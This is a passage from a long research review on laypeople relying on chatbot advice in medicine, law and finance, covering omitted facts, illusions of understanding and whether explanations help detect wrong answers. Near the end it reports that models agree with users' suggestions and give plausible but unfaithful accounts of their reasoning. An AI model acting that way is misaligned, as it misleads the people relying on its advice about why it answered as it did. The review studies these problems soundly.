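This time the exam format produced the fewest failures on the emergencies, and the most natural format produced the most. Fraile Navarro and colleagues have therefore withdrawn their earlier claim that natural conversation fixes the triage failures. They now argue that the format can raise or lower the measured failure rate.

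Much of the 50% comes from how the graders scored free answers. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically advised the patient to check their glucose and ketones (the acids in question) at once, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take any. The graders, which were also language models, had instructions to score only the main recommendation, so they marked this as C, a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A doctor who reviewed a small sample considered such answers safe and did not agree that the asthma cases belonged in the emergency department.

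The 51.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. But the reply doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues had no access to it and tested general-purpose models. Neither study involved patients, which matters because much of the advice depended on what the patient would do next. About 60% of the free answers recommended more urgent care only if some condition held, and 37% asked the patient a direct question. This is good advice for someone who owns a ketone meter and reads the whole answer, but it may not be for someone who stops reading at "get seen today" and books an evening appointment.

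### What the advice leaves out

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, examined how much harm could follow if someone treated a model's advice as complete and acted on it. They used 100 cases based on real requests that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Specialists and other physicians rated 4,249 possible actions across these cases by how much good or harm each would do. The latest version, from 2026, covers 20 notable models and four AI tools built for clinicians.

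Depending on the model, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst model was better than no care. No care is a fair baseline for patients who can't get an appointment, but it is far too low for those who would otherwise see a specialist.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a necessary test that the model never recommended. Omissions are especially hard for a layperson to catch. Discernment doesn't help, because nobody can accept or reject a test that the chatbot didn't mention, and, as Wu and colleagues point out, an incomplete answer looks the same as a complete one. They often counted an action as missing if the model implied it without stating it, so the true rate of harmful omissions is probably lower, although a patient may also miss an implied recommendation.

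Doctors wrote these cases and knew what to include, but every model still did worse when the researchers changed details that should not have affected the advice. Laypeople's messages presumably contain more such details. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) comes closer to ordinary use. Physicians judged 888 answers to 222 questions of the kind patients ask, and found 5% of Claude's answers and 13% of GPT-4o's unsafe. Those models are now old, and the researchers, unlike Bean and colleagues, did not study how patients would interpret the answers.

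### Facts that decide a legal case

A client who consults a lawyer has the same difficulty choosing what to mention. In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot study with 16 Chinese undergraduates, eight of them law students. Each student read about 50 real civil cases, spending two minutes on each. After each case, the researchers took the material away, and the student wrote to a legal assistant as if they were the plaintiff, asking whether the court would support their claims. Legal experts had marked two details in each case that the verdict depended on.

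The students without legal training included 68.1% of these details and the law students 86.6%. The laypeople's messages were only about 10% shorter, so the difference came mainly from what they chose to write about. They left out at least one of the two details in 44% of their messages, compared with 21% for the law students.

Sixteen students are a very small sample, and the task partly tested memory, where law students may have an advantage because they remember legal material better. Real plaintiffs don't have to memorise their own disputes, but they may have reasons to leave out facts that make them look bad. The 18-point gap suggests that legal training helps people see which facts matter, but it shouldn't be used to estimate how much real clients omit.

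Zhang and colleagues then gave incomplete messages from this exercise to GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5. The models explicitly pointed out that information was missing in only 4% to 7% of cases, and went straight to predicting the verdict in 34% to 41%. Most of the other answers gave general advice, though some of these explained how the outcome would depend on the missing facts.

One message concerned a farmer whose neighbour had taken 500 bundles of cornstalks from the farmer's field. It mentioned in passing that the two had signed a document after an earlier quarrel about sheep, but didn't say whether the document gave the neighbour the cornstalks. Kimi-K2.5 answered that the farmer could certainly sue and explained which papers to take to the court. A lawyer would have asked to see the document. The farmer had no reason to suspect that anything was missing from the answer, because it dealt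 with everything in the message.

*DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultations over several turns, found that models may start from a client's own account or misunderstanding of the law and present it back as a professional conclusion. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.562 on how well its consultations resolved the case. Models also did worse when clients most needed guidance, so tests with cooperative and well-informed clients overstate how well models advise.

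### Financial advice from short messages

The results in finance are more encouraging. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances to a language model and then request advice on spending and on investing. The 952 usable descriptions averaged 43 words, and only about a third mentioned a dollar amount.

The researchers fed these messages to GPT-5.2 and simulated the lives of 1,000 people who followed its advice every year from age 22. Each year, every simulated person sent a message written by a respondent of similar age, income and employment, with the figures updated to match the simulated person's situation. The researchers compared the results with what the respondents did in real life and with life-cycle theory, the standard economic account of how to spread saving, spending and risk over a lifetime.

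Most of the advice was sound. In every age group, more than 20% of the respondents had less than $10,000 in savings, while almost all the simulated people who followed GPT-5.2's advice had saved more than that by age 30. A third of respondents owned no shares, but nearly all of the simulated people owned some, mostly through diversified funds. The simulated people also held a smaller proportion of their wealth in shares after about age 45. The results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

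GPT-5.2 also made up for some of what people left out. Only 6% of people mentioned having cash within easy reach, but 84% of its answers did, usually to recommend an emergency fund. Filling such gaps is probably easier in finance than in medicine, because an emergency fund and a low-cost diversified fund suit most people whatever they write, while a diagnosis can depend on one symptom.

The advice was weaker where it had to fit the person's circumstances. When simulated people lost their jobs and their income fell by about half, GPT-5.2 had them cut their spending by a similar proportion, even if they had enough savings to cut less. In retirement, it almost never recommended withdrawing more than 4% of savings a year, a popular rule of thumb that is more cautious than the theory. It also rarely advised people to rebalance, that is, to restore the intended mix of investments after prices had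 changed. The researchers' detailed prompt improved the advice on spending and withdrawals but not on rebalancing, and few people know enough about finance to write such a prompt.

The advice also varied with who had written the message:

| Writers of the messages | Simulated wealth at 60, compared with everyone else | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| People who missed at least one of five financial-literacy questions | $46,000 (4.1%) lower | less money in shares |
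| People who had not used AI for financial advice | $100,000 (5.7%) lower | less saving |
| Women | $60,000 (4.1%) lower | less money in shares |

Incomes and market returns were the same in every simulation, so these gaps come only from the messages and the model's replies to them. Less wealth doesn't always mean worse advice, since someone who writes about debt may have good reason to take fewer risks. But people who knew less about finance, or had less practice with AI, got advice that left them somewhat poorer, which doesn't fit the hope that chatbots will help the least informed most.

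Choukhmane and colleagues separated the effect of what women wrote from the effect of stated gender by randomly adding "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to messages that gave no clue to the writer's gender. The recommended share of diversified equities in a given year was 1.5 percentage points lower for women's messages labelled female than for men's messages labelled male. About two-thirds of this gap came from what women wrote and a third from the label.

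A user couldn't detect the label's effect by sending the same message twice with different labels, because GPT-5.2's answers vary too much. When the researchers sent identical messages five times, the recommended share of equities typically varied by 6.5 points (the median standard deviation), about twelve times the effect of the label. Detecting a bias that small takes thousands of answers, and an individual user sees one or two.

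These figures all describe people who follow the model's advice exactly. Choukhmane and colleagues say they did not measure whether people would do so. In the medical trial, at least as much was lost after the model answered as before.

### Better models, and models that ask

Better models will remove some of the loss. According to *MedRoundsQA* (2026), which tests models in medical consultations over several turns, stronger models fail less often than weaker ones but in much the same ways. In 30% of the failures, the model never asked the few questions that reviewers considered decisive, such as whether a patient with suspected heart failure gets breathless lying down. In another 40%, it had enough information but still hedged or recommended a generic set of tests.

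Getting models to ask more questions is an obvious remedy, and people don't seem to mind being asked. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 people discuss their own health questions with two Google chatbots, an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and one that the researchers had trained to ask for more context. Participants rated the questioning version as more helpful and better tailored to their situation. These are only impressions, and the study did not test whether the answers were more accurate.

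*SymptomAI* (2026) did measure accuracy. It randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to one of five AI agents. Agents that conducted a full interview about symptoms before offering a diagnosis were substantially more accurate than agents that let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The agents' diagnoses were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations, although the clinicians couldn't ask their own questions. The study relied on users' own reports of what had been wrong with them, but the users had real symptoms, and the result is good evidence that interviewing helps a model reach the right diagnosis.

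Zhang and colleagues tested how much of the accuracy lost to missing facts a model can recover by asking questions. They gave ten models incomplete accounts of 432 Chinese court cases and had them predict the verdicts, scoring agreement with the court on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 5, the best of them, scored 0.431 without asking anything, 0.518 after up to three rounds of questions, and 0.646 with a complete account from the start. Asking questions thus closed about 40% of the gap between its scores with incomplete and complete accounts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was about 26%. In a separate test, Claude Opus 5's score fell to 0.386 when its questions missed the decisive facts. A language model played the client throughout and answered cooperatively, so real clients might well have supplied less information.

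Questions help mainly with the first loss, in which the model lacks the facts, and much less with the second, in which the model mentions the right answer but the user doesn't take it up. Suppose perfect questioning had brought a relevant condition into 95% of the conversations in Bean and colleagues' study, the same rate as when the models had the full scenario. If participants had still listed one in no more than half of those cases, at most about 48% of them would have named a relevant condition, roughly the same share as in the control group, which used a search engine.

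That second loss persists with newer models. In a randomised experiment, Wu and colleagues had 101 American physicians write treatment plans for their cases, partly with help from GPT-5.4. The physicians did better with AI than without it, but still worse than leading models working alone. Those who used it exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it on average and often left out its good recommendations. If they had adopted all of its suggestions, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and GPT-5.4's advice. Laypeople are less able than these physicians to recognise a good suggestion, and no trial seems to have measured yet what they conclude after talking to a 2026 model.

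Developers could shrink the second loss by having the model interview the user thoroughly and then commit to one answer, so that the user no longer has to choose from a list. With a model as accurate as the best current ones, this would probably lead more patients to the right diagnosis, because the result would depend less on their judgement. But when the answer was wrong, they would see no alternative that might make them hesitate.

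## Feeling that one understands an explanation, and understanding it

Even when a chatbot commits to one answer, its explanation might give the user a reason to hesitate. That only works if people notice when they haven't understood, and often they don't. Psychologists call it an illusion of understanding when someone believes they understand something better than a test shows they do. One well-known line of research on this illusion began with household objects.

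### Rate, explain, rate again

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the standard experiment, which Rozenblit and Keil published in 2002. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote an explanation in which each step had to cause the next. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

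People rated their understanding higher before they tried to explain something than afterwards. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for national capitals, film plots or cooking pasta. People usually notice at once when they don't know a capital, but someone who can do up a zipper may assume they know how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes how easily people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. A person who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works probably wants to know how to pair it with a phone. Similarly, a patient who knows when to take a pill may feel that they understand the drug.

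Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) point out in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* that people often give lower ratings the second time even if nothing has happened in between. To show that explaining caused a fall in the ratings, a study therefore needs a control group that explains nothing.

### Searching the internet

Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), in *Searching for Explanations*, ran nine experiments and found that searching the internet for explanations raised people's estimates of their own knowledge. They concluded that people mistake access to information for their own understanding of it. Fisher gives the example of passengers on a flight without Wi-Fi, who discover that the knowledge they usually get online isn't their own. A patient who could follow a chatbot's explanation at home may make the same discovery in the doctor's office.

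People who have just looked something up do know more, but that alone can't account for their higher confidence in their ability to explain it. *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) compared people who searched for explanations with people who read the same explanations without searching. The searchers still rated their ability to explain higher.

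This result may not apply to chatbots. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, predicts that the illusion will grow as outside sources supply answers more seamlessly, but it presents no data on this. Eliseev and Marsh's finding also gives some reason to doubt the prediction. If searching inflates people's confidence, a chatbot that searches for them might inflate it less.

### The easiness effect

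Chatbots are also good at putting difficult things simply, and simple wording can itself affect how readers judge a claim. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (2021) summarises a 2012 experiment in which the psychologist Lisa Scharrer and colleagues gave laypeople short arguments for causal claims about medical issues. One version of each text was full of technical terms, and the other replaced them with familiar words. The science was equally complex in both, so a reliable judgement took expertise either way. Readers of the easy version agreed with the claim more, trusted their own judgement of it more, and had less desire to consult an expert.

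The group found the same in 2017 with real articles, some from the popular press and some written for experts. Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy* quotes their explanation that simple accounts may give "the impression of having already obtained a fairly complete picture". According to the British Psychological Society, the readers admitted they were not completely confident but were still less likely to say they needed an expert.

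Many of these experiments used invented claims so that readers would have no prior opinion. The 2021 study instead recruited students who already believed that people are the main cause of climate change. Easy wording made them view a claim more favourably only when the claim agreed with that belief. The evidence is modest, since the study covered 43 students and one topic, but it suggests that simple explanations are most risky when they agree with what the reader already believes. For example, a patient who already wants to avoid an operation would be especially open to a clear explanation of why it is unnecessary.

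In earlier experiments that the 2021 study reviews, warning readers that a claim was controversial or that the topic was very complex weakened the effect of easy wording but did not remove it. Easy wording even made up for an obviously unreliable source.

There still seems to be no direct replication with text written by a language model. It would need to measure whether readers want to consult an expert, which most studies of AI simplification leave out. It would also need to account for real gains in understanding. When psychologists at the University of Cologne simplified video summaries of scientific studies, viewers found them more credible and felt more confident in their own ability to evaluate the research, but they also understood the content better, as the German science news service idw reports. Some of the extra confidence may therefore be justified, but judging whether a study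 is any good also takes knowledge that a summary rarely supplies.

### Clarity as a signal to stop

Nguyen, in *The seductions of clarity*, offers a philosophical account of why easy explanations might have this effect. Nobody has time to investigate every question fully, so people need some signal that they have thought enough. Nguyen supposes that they often rely on their feelings, continuing while they feel confused and stopping when things feel clear. The feeling of clarity usually accompanies real understanding but can also occur without it. Anyone who can produce that feeling artificially can get people to stop investigating before they find the flaws in an explanation.

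To imitate understanding, a manipulator has to imitate what understanding lets people do, such as sorting things into categories, seeing connections and coming up with new explanations. A conspiracy theory does this very well, because it can explain every event and doesn't have to be accurate. Nguyen's other main example is the use of simple scores for complicated values, such as the Human Development Index, which reduces a country's quality of life to one number. Its makers needn't have meant to mislead anyone. Nguyen compares such cases to an excellent pastry shop, which makes it harder to eat healthily even though the baker means no harm.

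Nguyen argues that the advice to ignore the feeling of understanding and rely on tests suits researchers with plenty of time, but not people making everyday decisions. The philosopher J.D. Trout takes roughly this approach to science, judging explanations by whether they lead to good predictions. Nguyen's objection seems right for most patients and clients, who have to decide about a filling or a mortgage soon and can't test the explanation first.

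Part of the argument fits chatbots well, because the graders whose scores shape their training probably like answers that seem clear. In a footnote, Nguyen adopts the idea that if a feature spreads because of some effect it has, that effect becomes part of its function, whatever its designers intended. Giving users a feeling of clarity would then be part of the function of chatbot explanations. But graders also reward correct answers, while Nguyen's manipulators are free to ignore accuracy. The feeling of clarity that a good model's explanations give should therefore be much better justified than the feeling a conspiracy theory gives.

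Nguyen accepts that the argument can only make it plausible that clarity ends inquiry, and that whether it does is an empirical question. The easiness effect supports the claim, since readers of simple texts were less inclined to ask an expert. The Cologne experiment counts somewhat against it, because viewers of the simplified videos were no less interested in learning more. Perhaps clarity makes people feel less need for a second opinion without making them less curious. Asking a chatbot another question takes almost no effort, yet the physicians in Wu and colleagues' experiment asked few follow-up questions, possibly just because they were in a hurry. A proper test would vary how clear a chatbot's explanation seemed while keeping its content the same, and count how many people asked a follow-up question or went to an expert.

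In *The dark side of clarity*, Nie (2024) argues that such experiences can sometimes even compel belief. Asking another question would be of little use to someone in that position.

### What people learn from a language model

*Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on learning from chatbots. Across seven experiments, 10,462 participants learned about a topic from either a language model's summary or ordinary web links, then wrote advice on it. Those who used the model wrote sparser and less original advice. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) describes one experiment in which 1,501 people judged the advice without knowing how its writers had learned. They rated the model users' advice as less helpful, informative and trustworthy,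 and were less willing to adopt it.

Melumad and Yun predicted this difference even when both groups saw the same core facts, because people who read a summary don't have to find sources and put them together. Participants still reported developing shallower knowledge when the summary included live web links.

That last finding is nearly the opposite of an illusion. People who learned from the model felt less knowledgeable than the web searchers did, and what they wrote was in fact thinner. They may still have overestimated their knowledge.

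The advice-writing task is also an imperfect test of knowledge. Participants who used the model felt less invested in their advice, so they may have known more than they wrote. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. Someone reading about their own diagnosis has a much stronger reason to think about it.

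*Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (2025) gives better evidence that readers can't feel the difference between thinking they understand and understanding. Guo, Sohn and colleagues had 150 people read summaries of medical research written for the public by language models or humans. Readers rated the two kinds about equally but understood the human-written ones significantly better. Newer models may have caught up since, but the result still shows that readers' ratings can fail to reflect a real difference in how much they understand.

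Court judgments are harder to understand because the reader has to see how the facts, evidence and law led to the ruling. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentLens*, surveyed 34 people in China who had been through legal proceedings and had no legal training. About 71% had trouble with the sections on whether evidence was admissible, and 85% had felt anxious, helpless or dissatisfied because they couldn't understand their judgment. The researchers then built a tool, also called JudgmentLens, that lays out the structure of a case, explains it, and links each explanation to the passage it came from.

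Sixteen people without legal training tried both the tool and an ordinary PDF. With the tool they worked faster, found the task less demanding and felt that they understood the decision better, but their comprehension scores did not differ reliably between the two. The feeling of understanding better could be an illusion, or it could reflect a real improvement that was too small to detect with 16 people. Reaching the same understanding in less time is still useful, and so is being less anxious. But a person deciding whether to appeal needs to know why they lost, and so far the only evidence that the tool helps with that is the participants' own impression.

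LeCompte's *Effects of AI-generated Financial News Summaries* describes a study in which Cho, Huang, Pacelli and Rennekamp (2026) gave business-school graduate students news articles with or without an AI summary and tested what they recalled. The researchers also compared how the stock market responded to 1,734 Wall Street Journal articles, about a third of which carried such a summary. Recall is narrower than understanding, since an investor may remember that a company's profits fell without knowing whether that is a reason to sell. Business students are also a poor stand-in for ordinary savers, because they already know what most of the terms mean.

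### Studies that only ask people how well they understand

Many experiments measure only the reader's impression. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts of how various AI systems had reached their decisions. Such a chart might show which facts about an applicant counted most in a decision. Participants saw the charts both with and without an explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol. The explanations raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales, and people with the least experience of such charts gained the most.

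These results show that people liked having the explanations and found the charts less confusing, but not that anyone understood the AI systems better. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't measure understanding objectively. They could have tested it by asking participants to predict what a system would decide in a new case.

Truss and colleagues also report a statistical analysis in which perceived understanding accounts for much of the rise in trust. But both measures are participants' own ratings, so someone who simply enjoyed a fluent paragraph might have given higher ratings on both. The analysis can't distinguish that person from one who understood how the system worked and trusted it for that reason.

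People's ratings of their own understanding wouldn't reveal a bad explanation either. For studies such as *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, researchers have made physics videos that present common misconceptions as correct science. According to *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025), such explanations can leave viewers feeling strongly that they have understood.

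A simplified text can also feel clearer because it leaves out information. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers with scientific or technical backgrounds preferred a language model's version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgements. The model had simplified the text partly by replacing terms such as "NP-hard", which describes a precise class of difficult computing problems, with generic phrases. This makes a text more readable but less exact, and a reader who didn't know the original term can't tell what the replacement left out.

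### Evidence that simplification and tutoring help

There is also good evidence on the other side, the best of it from a far larger experiment than most of those above. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 4,563 people to read short texts in their original form, in a version simplified by Google's Gemini, or in both. The texts covered six areas, and the researchers excluded anyone with an educational background in the area they were to read about. Each text came with two multiple-choice questions with five options each.

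People who read the simplified texts answered 48.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for the originals. The gain was 14.6 percentage points for biomedical articles, 5.5 for finance and 3.5 for law. On one biomedical question, accuracy rose by 38 points. The overall gain persisted when readers could not look back at the text. Simplification tended to help most with questions that few readers of the original could answer, which makes sense because a text that people already understand leaves little room for improvement.

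Guidroz and colleagues work for Google, but their experiment was randomised and used an objective test, so the gain is hard to dismiss. They also took unusual care over the simplification. Other Gemini models checked test texts for lost, added or distorted information, and the system revised its instructions over 824 rounds. The response to an ordinary request to "explain this simply" is not checked this way, although current models are much better than Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did the rewriting.

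Even so, readers of the simplified texts got more than half the questions wrong, on a test where guessing would get 20% right. They were also more confident in their answers and found the task easier. In biomedicine, both confidence and accuracy rose. Confidence also rose significantly in biology and in literature and philosophy, but the paper highlights no gain in accuracy in either area, so confidence there may have risen more than understanding.

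PsyPost's *Generative AI simplifies science communication, boosts public trust in scientists* reports a similar gain. In an experiment by Markowitz, 250 people read AI-written and human-written summaries of scientific papers, answered a multiple-choice question about each and restated the findings in their own words. They understood the AI-written summaries better. Guo, Sohn and colleagues found the reverse, perhaps because they used human summaries written specifically for the public. A language model can clearly make an expert's text easier for laypeople to follow, but it may not do so better than a skilled human writer.

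Tutoring gives the learner practice as well as explanations. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, a meta-analysis, combined 12 randomised trials in which 955 students learned with or without a language model that adapted to them. Students with the model scored 0.53 standard deviations higher on tests of knowledge. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move an average student to about the 70th percentile. But results varied widely between trials, and the analysis rates the certainty of this result as very low. A new trial's result would be expected to fall between −0.81 and 1.88 standard deviations (the prediction interval), so some uses of such tools could harm learning.

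*The calculator analogy* describes four other meta-analyses from 2025 that also found mostly positive effects on learning. One exception is a study cited in *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported being more engaged but did worse on a test than students who used traditional methods. Measuring only engagement would have made ChatGPT look like the better method.

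Students also differ from clients in ways that favour tutoring. They have a course to follow, weeks to practise and an exam that shows them what they got wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot about a lease usually wants an answer that evening, and may never find out whether they understood it.

### Asking users to explain back

A chatbot could test whether its users understand an answer by asking them to explain it back. To see how explaining affects people's estimates of their own understanding, Meyers and colleagues had 240 people rate how well they understood six devices, explain one of them, and then rate all six again. Ratings fell for the device people had explained and for the other five. Two further experiments, which included a control group that copied out a text instead, also found that explaining one thing lowered people's ratings of how well they understood other things. For example,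 people felt they knew less about how snow forms after trying to explain a zipper.

Explaining does reduce the illusion, at least by people's own ratings, but it does so indiscriminately. A patient who struggles to explain a diagnosis may lose confidence in the parts they understood as well as in those they didn't. Even so, explaining back might counteract the easiness effect by making people more willing to listen to an expert. In earlier work by the same group, people who had tried and failed to explain an economic issue moved their opinions further towards the consensus of economists than towards that of the general public. The same happened when they had tried to explain how a helicopter takes off instead.

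Explaining also helps people learn. Meyers and colleagues cite research in which it often worked better than reading the material twice. None of this work involved chatbot explanations, and a chatbot user could reword the text on the screen, so the chatbot would have to hide its answer first. It could then ask a question whose answer follows from the explanation but isn't stated in it, much as Rozenblit and Keil did. For example, a saver who has read that a fund charges 1% a year should be able to work out what happens to the fee in dollars if their savings double.

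A wrong answer to such a question would show the saver which part of the explanation they had misunderstood, but not whether the explanation itself was correct. If the chatbot says the fund charges 1% when it charges 2%, a saver who has understood the chatbot perfectly will pass the test and still expect to pay half the true fee.

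## Whether explanations help laypeople spot wrong answers

A saver who understands a wrong explanation perfectly might still reject it if something about it looked suspicious. That would happen regularly only if explanations of wrong answers looked worse to the reader than explanations of right ones. Suppose explanations seem convincing for a share $g$ of right answers and a share $b$ of wrong ones. A reader who has nothing else to go on, and accepts an answer only when its explanation seems convincing, has

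$$\text{discernment} = g - b.$$

If 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones come with convincing explanations, a reader who accepts every convincingly explained answer and rejects the rest will accept four out of five errors. This reader's discernment, the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, is 10 percentage points. If both rates are 90%, the explanations don't help the reader tell right answers from wrong ones, however clear they are. They may even do harm, because someone who would have doubted the answer alone now has a reason to believe it.

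### Why wrong answers come with good explanations

A language model can write fluent supporting detail for almost any answer, including a wrong one. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) used this ability to prepare an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked ChatGPT why the wrong answer to each of 12 factual questions was correct. It produced a paragraph of supporting details each time, and only three of the 12 paragraphs contradicted themselves. The paragraphs were similar to those ChatGPT wrote when given only the question.

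The reasons a model states may also have little to do with how it produced the answer. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) distinguish how convincing an explanation seems (its plausibility) from how accurately it reflects the process behind the answer (its faithfulness). They argue that models' explanations of their own answers are highly plausible but of questionable faithfulness. A model generates its explanation the same way it generates its answer, without information about how it reached that answer. Models also tend to agree with their users. If a patient suggests that stress is causing their chest pain, a model might agree because of the suggestion and then list only medical reasons. The patient could check every reason without discovering that their own suggestion had decided the answer.

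Evidence suggests that these explanations carry some information. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models' explanations helped other models predict the explaining model's behavior in related cases, and the best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations also helped people make such predictions. According to *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), larger models explain their decisions more faithfully, although one way of prompting them made their explanations more human-looking and less faithful.

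Predicting a model's behaviour is useful for testing the model, but a patient wants to know whether a particular diagnosis is right. Even an explanation that shows exactly how the model reached a wrong diagnosis helps only if the patient can recognise the mistake. Many users also assume that they are getting this kind of explanation. In interviews that Kim and colleagues held before their experiment, nine of 16 people thought ChatGPT's explanations were at least somewhat faithful to how it had reached its answers.

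### What explanations do to agreement

In many early studies of AI explanations, done before chatbots became common, the AI was much more accurate than the people using it, so anything that made them agree with it more also raised their scores. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by choosing questions on which the AI and unaided people did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and, for the LSAT, a short argument that the researchers wrote or adapted from a test-preparation book.

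The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this question with a chatbot in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. Eighty people each judged 20 claims, half of them true, which other people had written to fool fact-checkers. One group saw only the claims. The other four groups also saw either ten passages from Wikipedia, an explanation by ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5), both, or a pair of ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false. The table shows how often people judged correctly, depending on whether ChatGPT's single explanation reached the right verdict.

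| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

People were about as accurate overall with explanations (74%) as with passages (73%), and explanations cut the time per claim from 2.5 minutes to 1.0. But accuracy with explanations was that high because ChatGPT judged 78% of the claims correctly. On the claims it got wrong, people were less accurate with its explanations than with no help.

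Si and colleagues didn't show any group ChatGPT's verdict without its explanation, so they couldn't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of being told an answer. Kim and colleagues included an answer-only condition. They gave 308 American adults eight questions each, all with two possible answers, and showed them responses from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. For each question, Theta gave the answer alone or added an explanation, three clickable sources, or both.

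| What Theta showed | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. People therefore found Theta's wrong answers more believable than its right ones, which is why discernment starts below zero. Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11.0 points and of wrong answers by 4.6. Discernment therefore improved slightly, but Kim and colleagues don't report the gain as statistically significant, and it came with more overreliance. Sources, by contrast, raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance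 of wrong ones. The sources were all real and mostly accurate, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one.

The experiment also offers some evidence that explanations make people less likely to ask follow-up questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer alone, 65.3% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 27.6% when it added an explanation. The drop was about as large for right answers, so the explanations satisfied people whether the answer was right or wrong.

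Making explanations more persuasive doesn't seem to help either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations of varying persuasiveness increased reliance on the AI without meaningfully improving average accuracy. Fewer people outperformed the AI when they saw persuasive explanations than when they saw only its prediction.

### Five ways to present an exam answer

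Palod and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of chatbot explanations, using Indian entrance-exam problems on which half the AI's answers were wrong. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its working at length, in a reasoning trace, before it answers. There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw the full trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct, or a two-sided explanation of why it might be correct and why it might not. Other models wrote the summaries and explanations afterwards.

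| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |

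Calculating from the precision and recall figures in the same paper gives slightly different numbers but the same pattern. People accepted 53.3% of wrong answers with the answer alone (discernment of 7.6 points), 58.4% with a one-sided explanation (16.6 points), 55.2% with the trace (20.8 points) and 46.9% with a two-sided explanation (20.8 points).

Palod and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Discernment was about the same with traces as with two-sided explanations, and so was accuracy, at about 60%. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation, although they write in the introduction that traces and after-the-fact explanations increased it. Summaries, like two-sided explanations, raised acceptance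 of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones.

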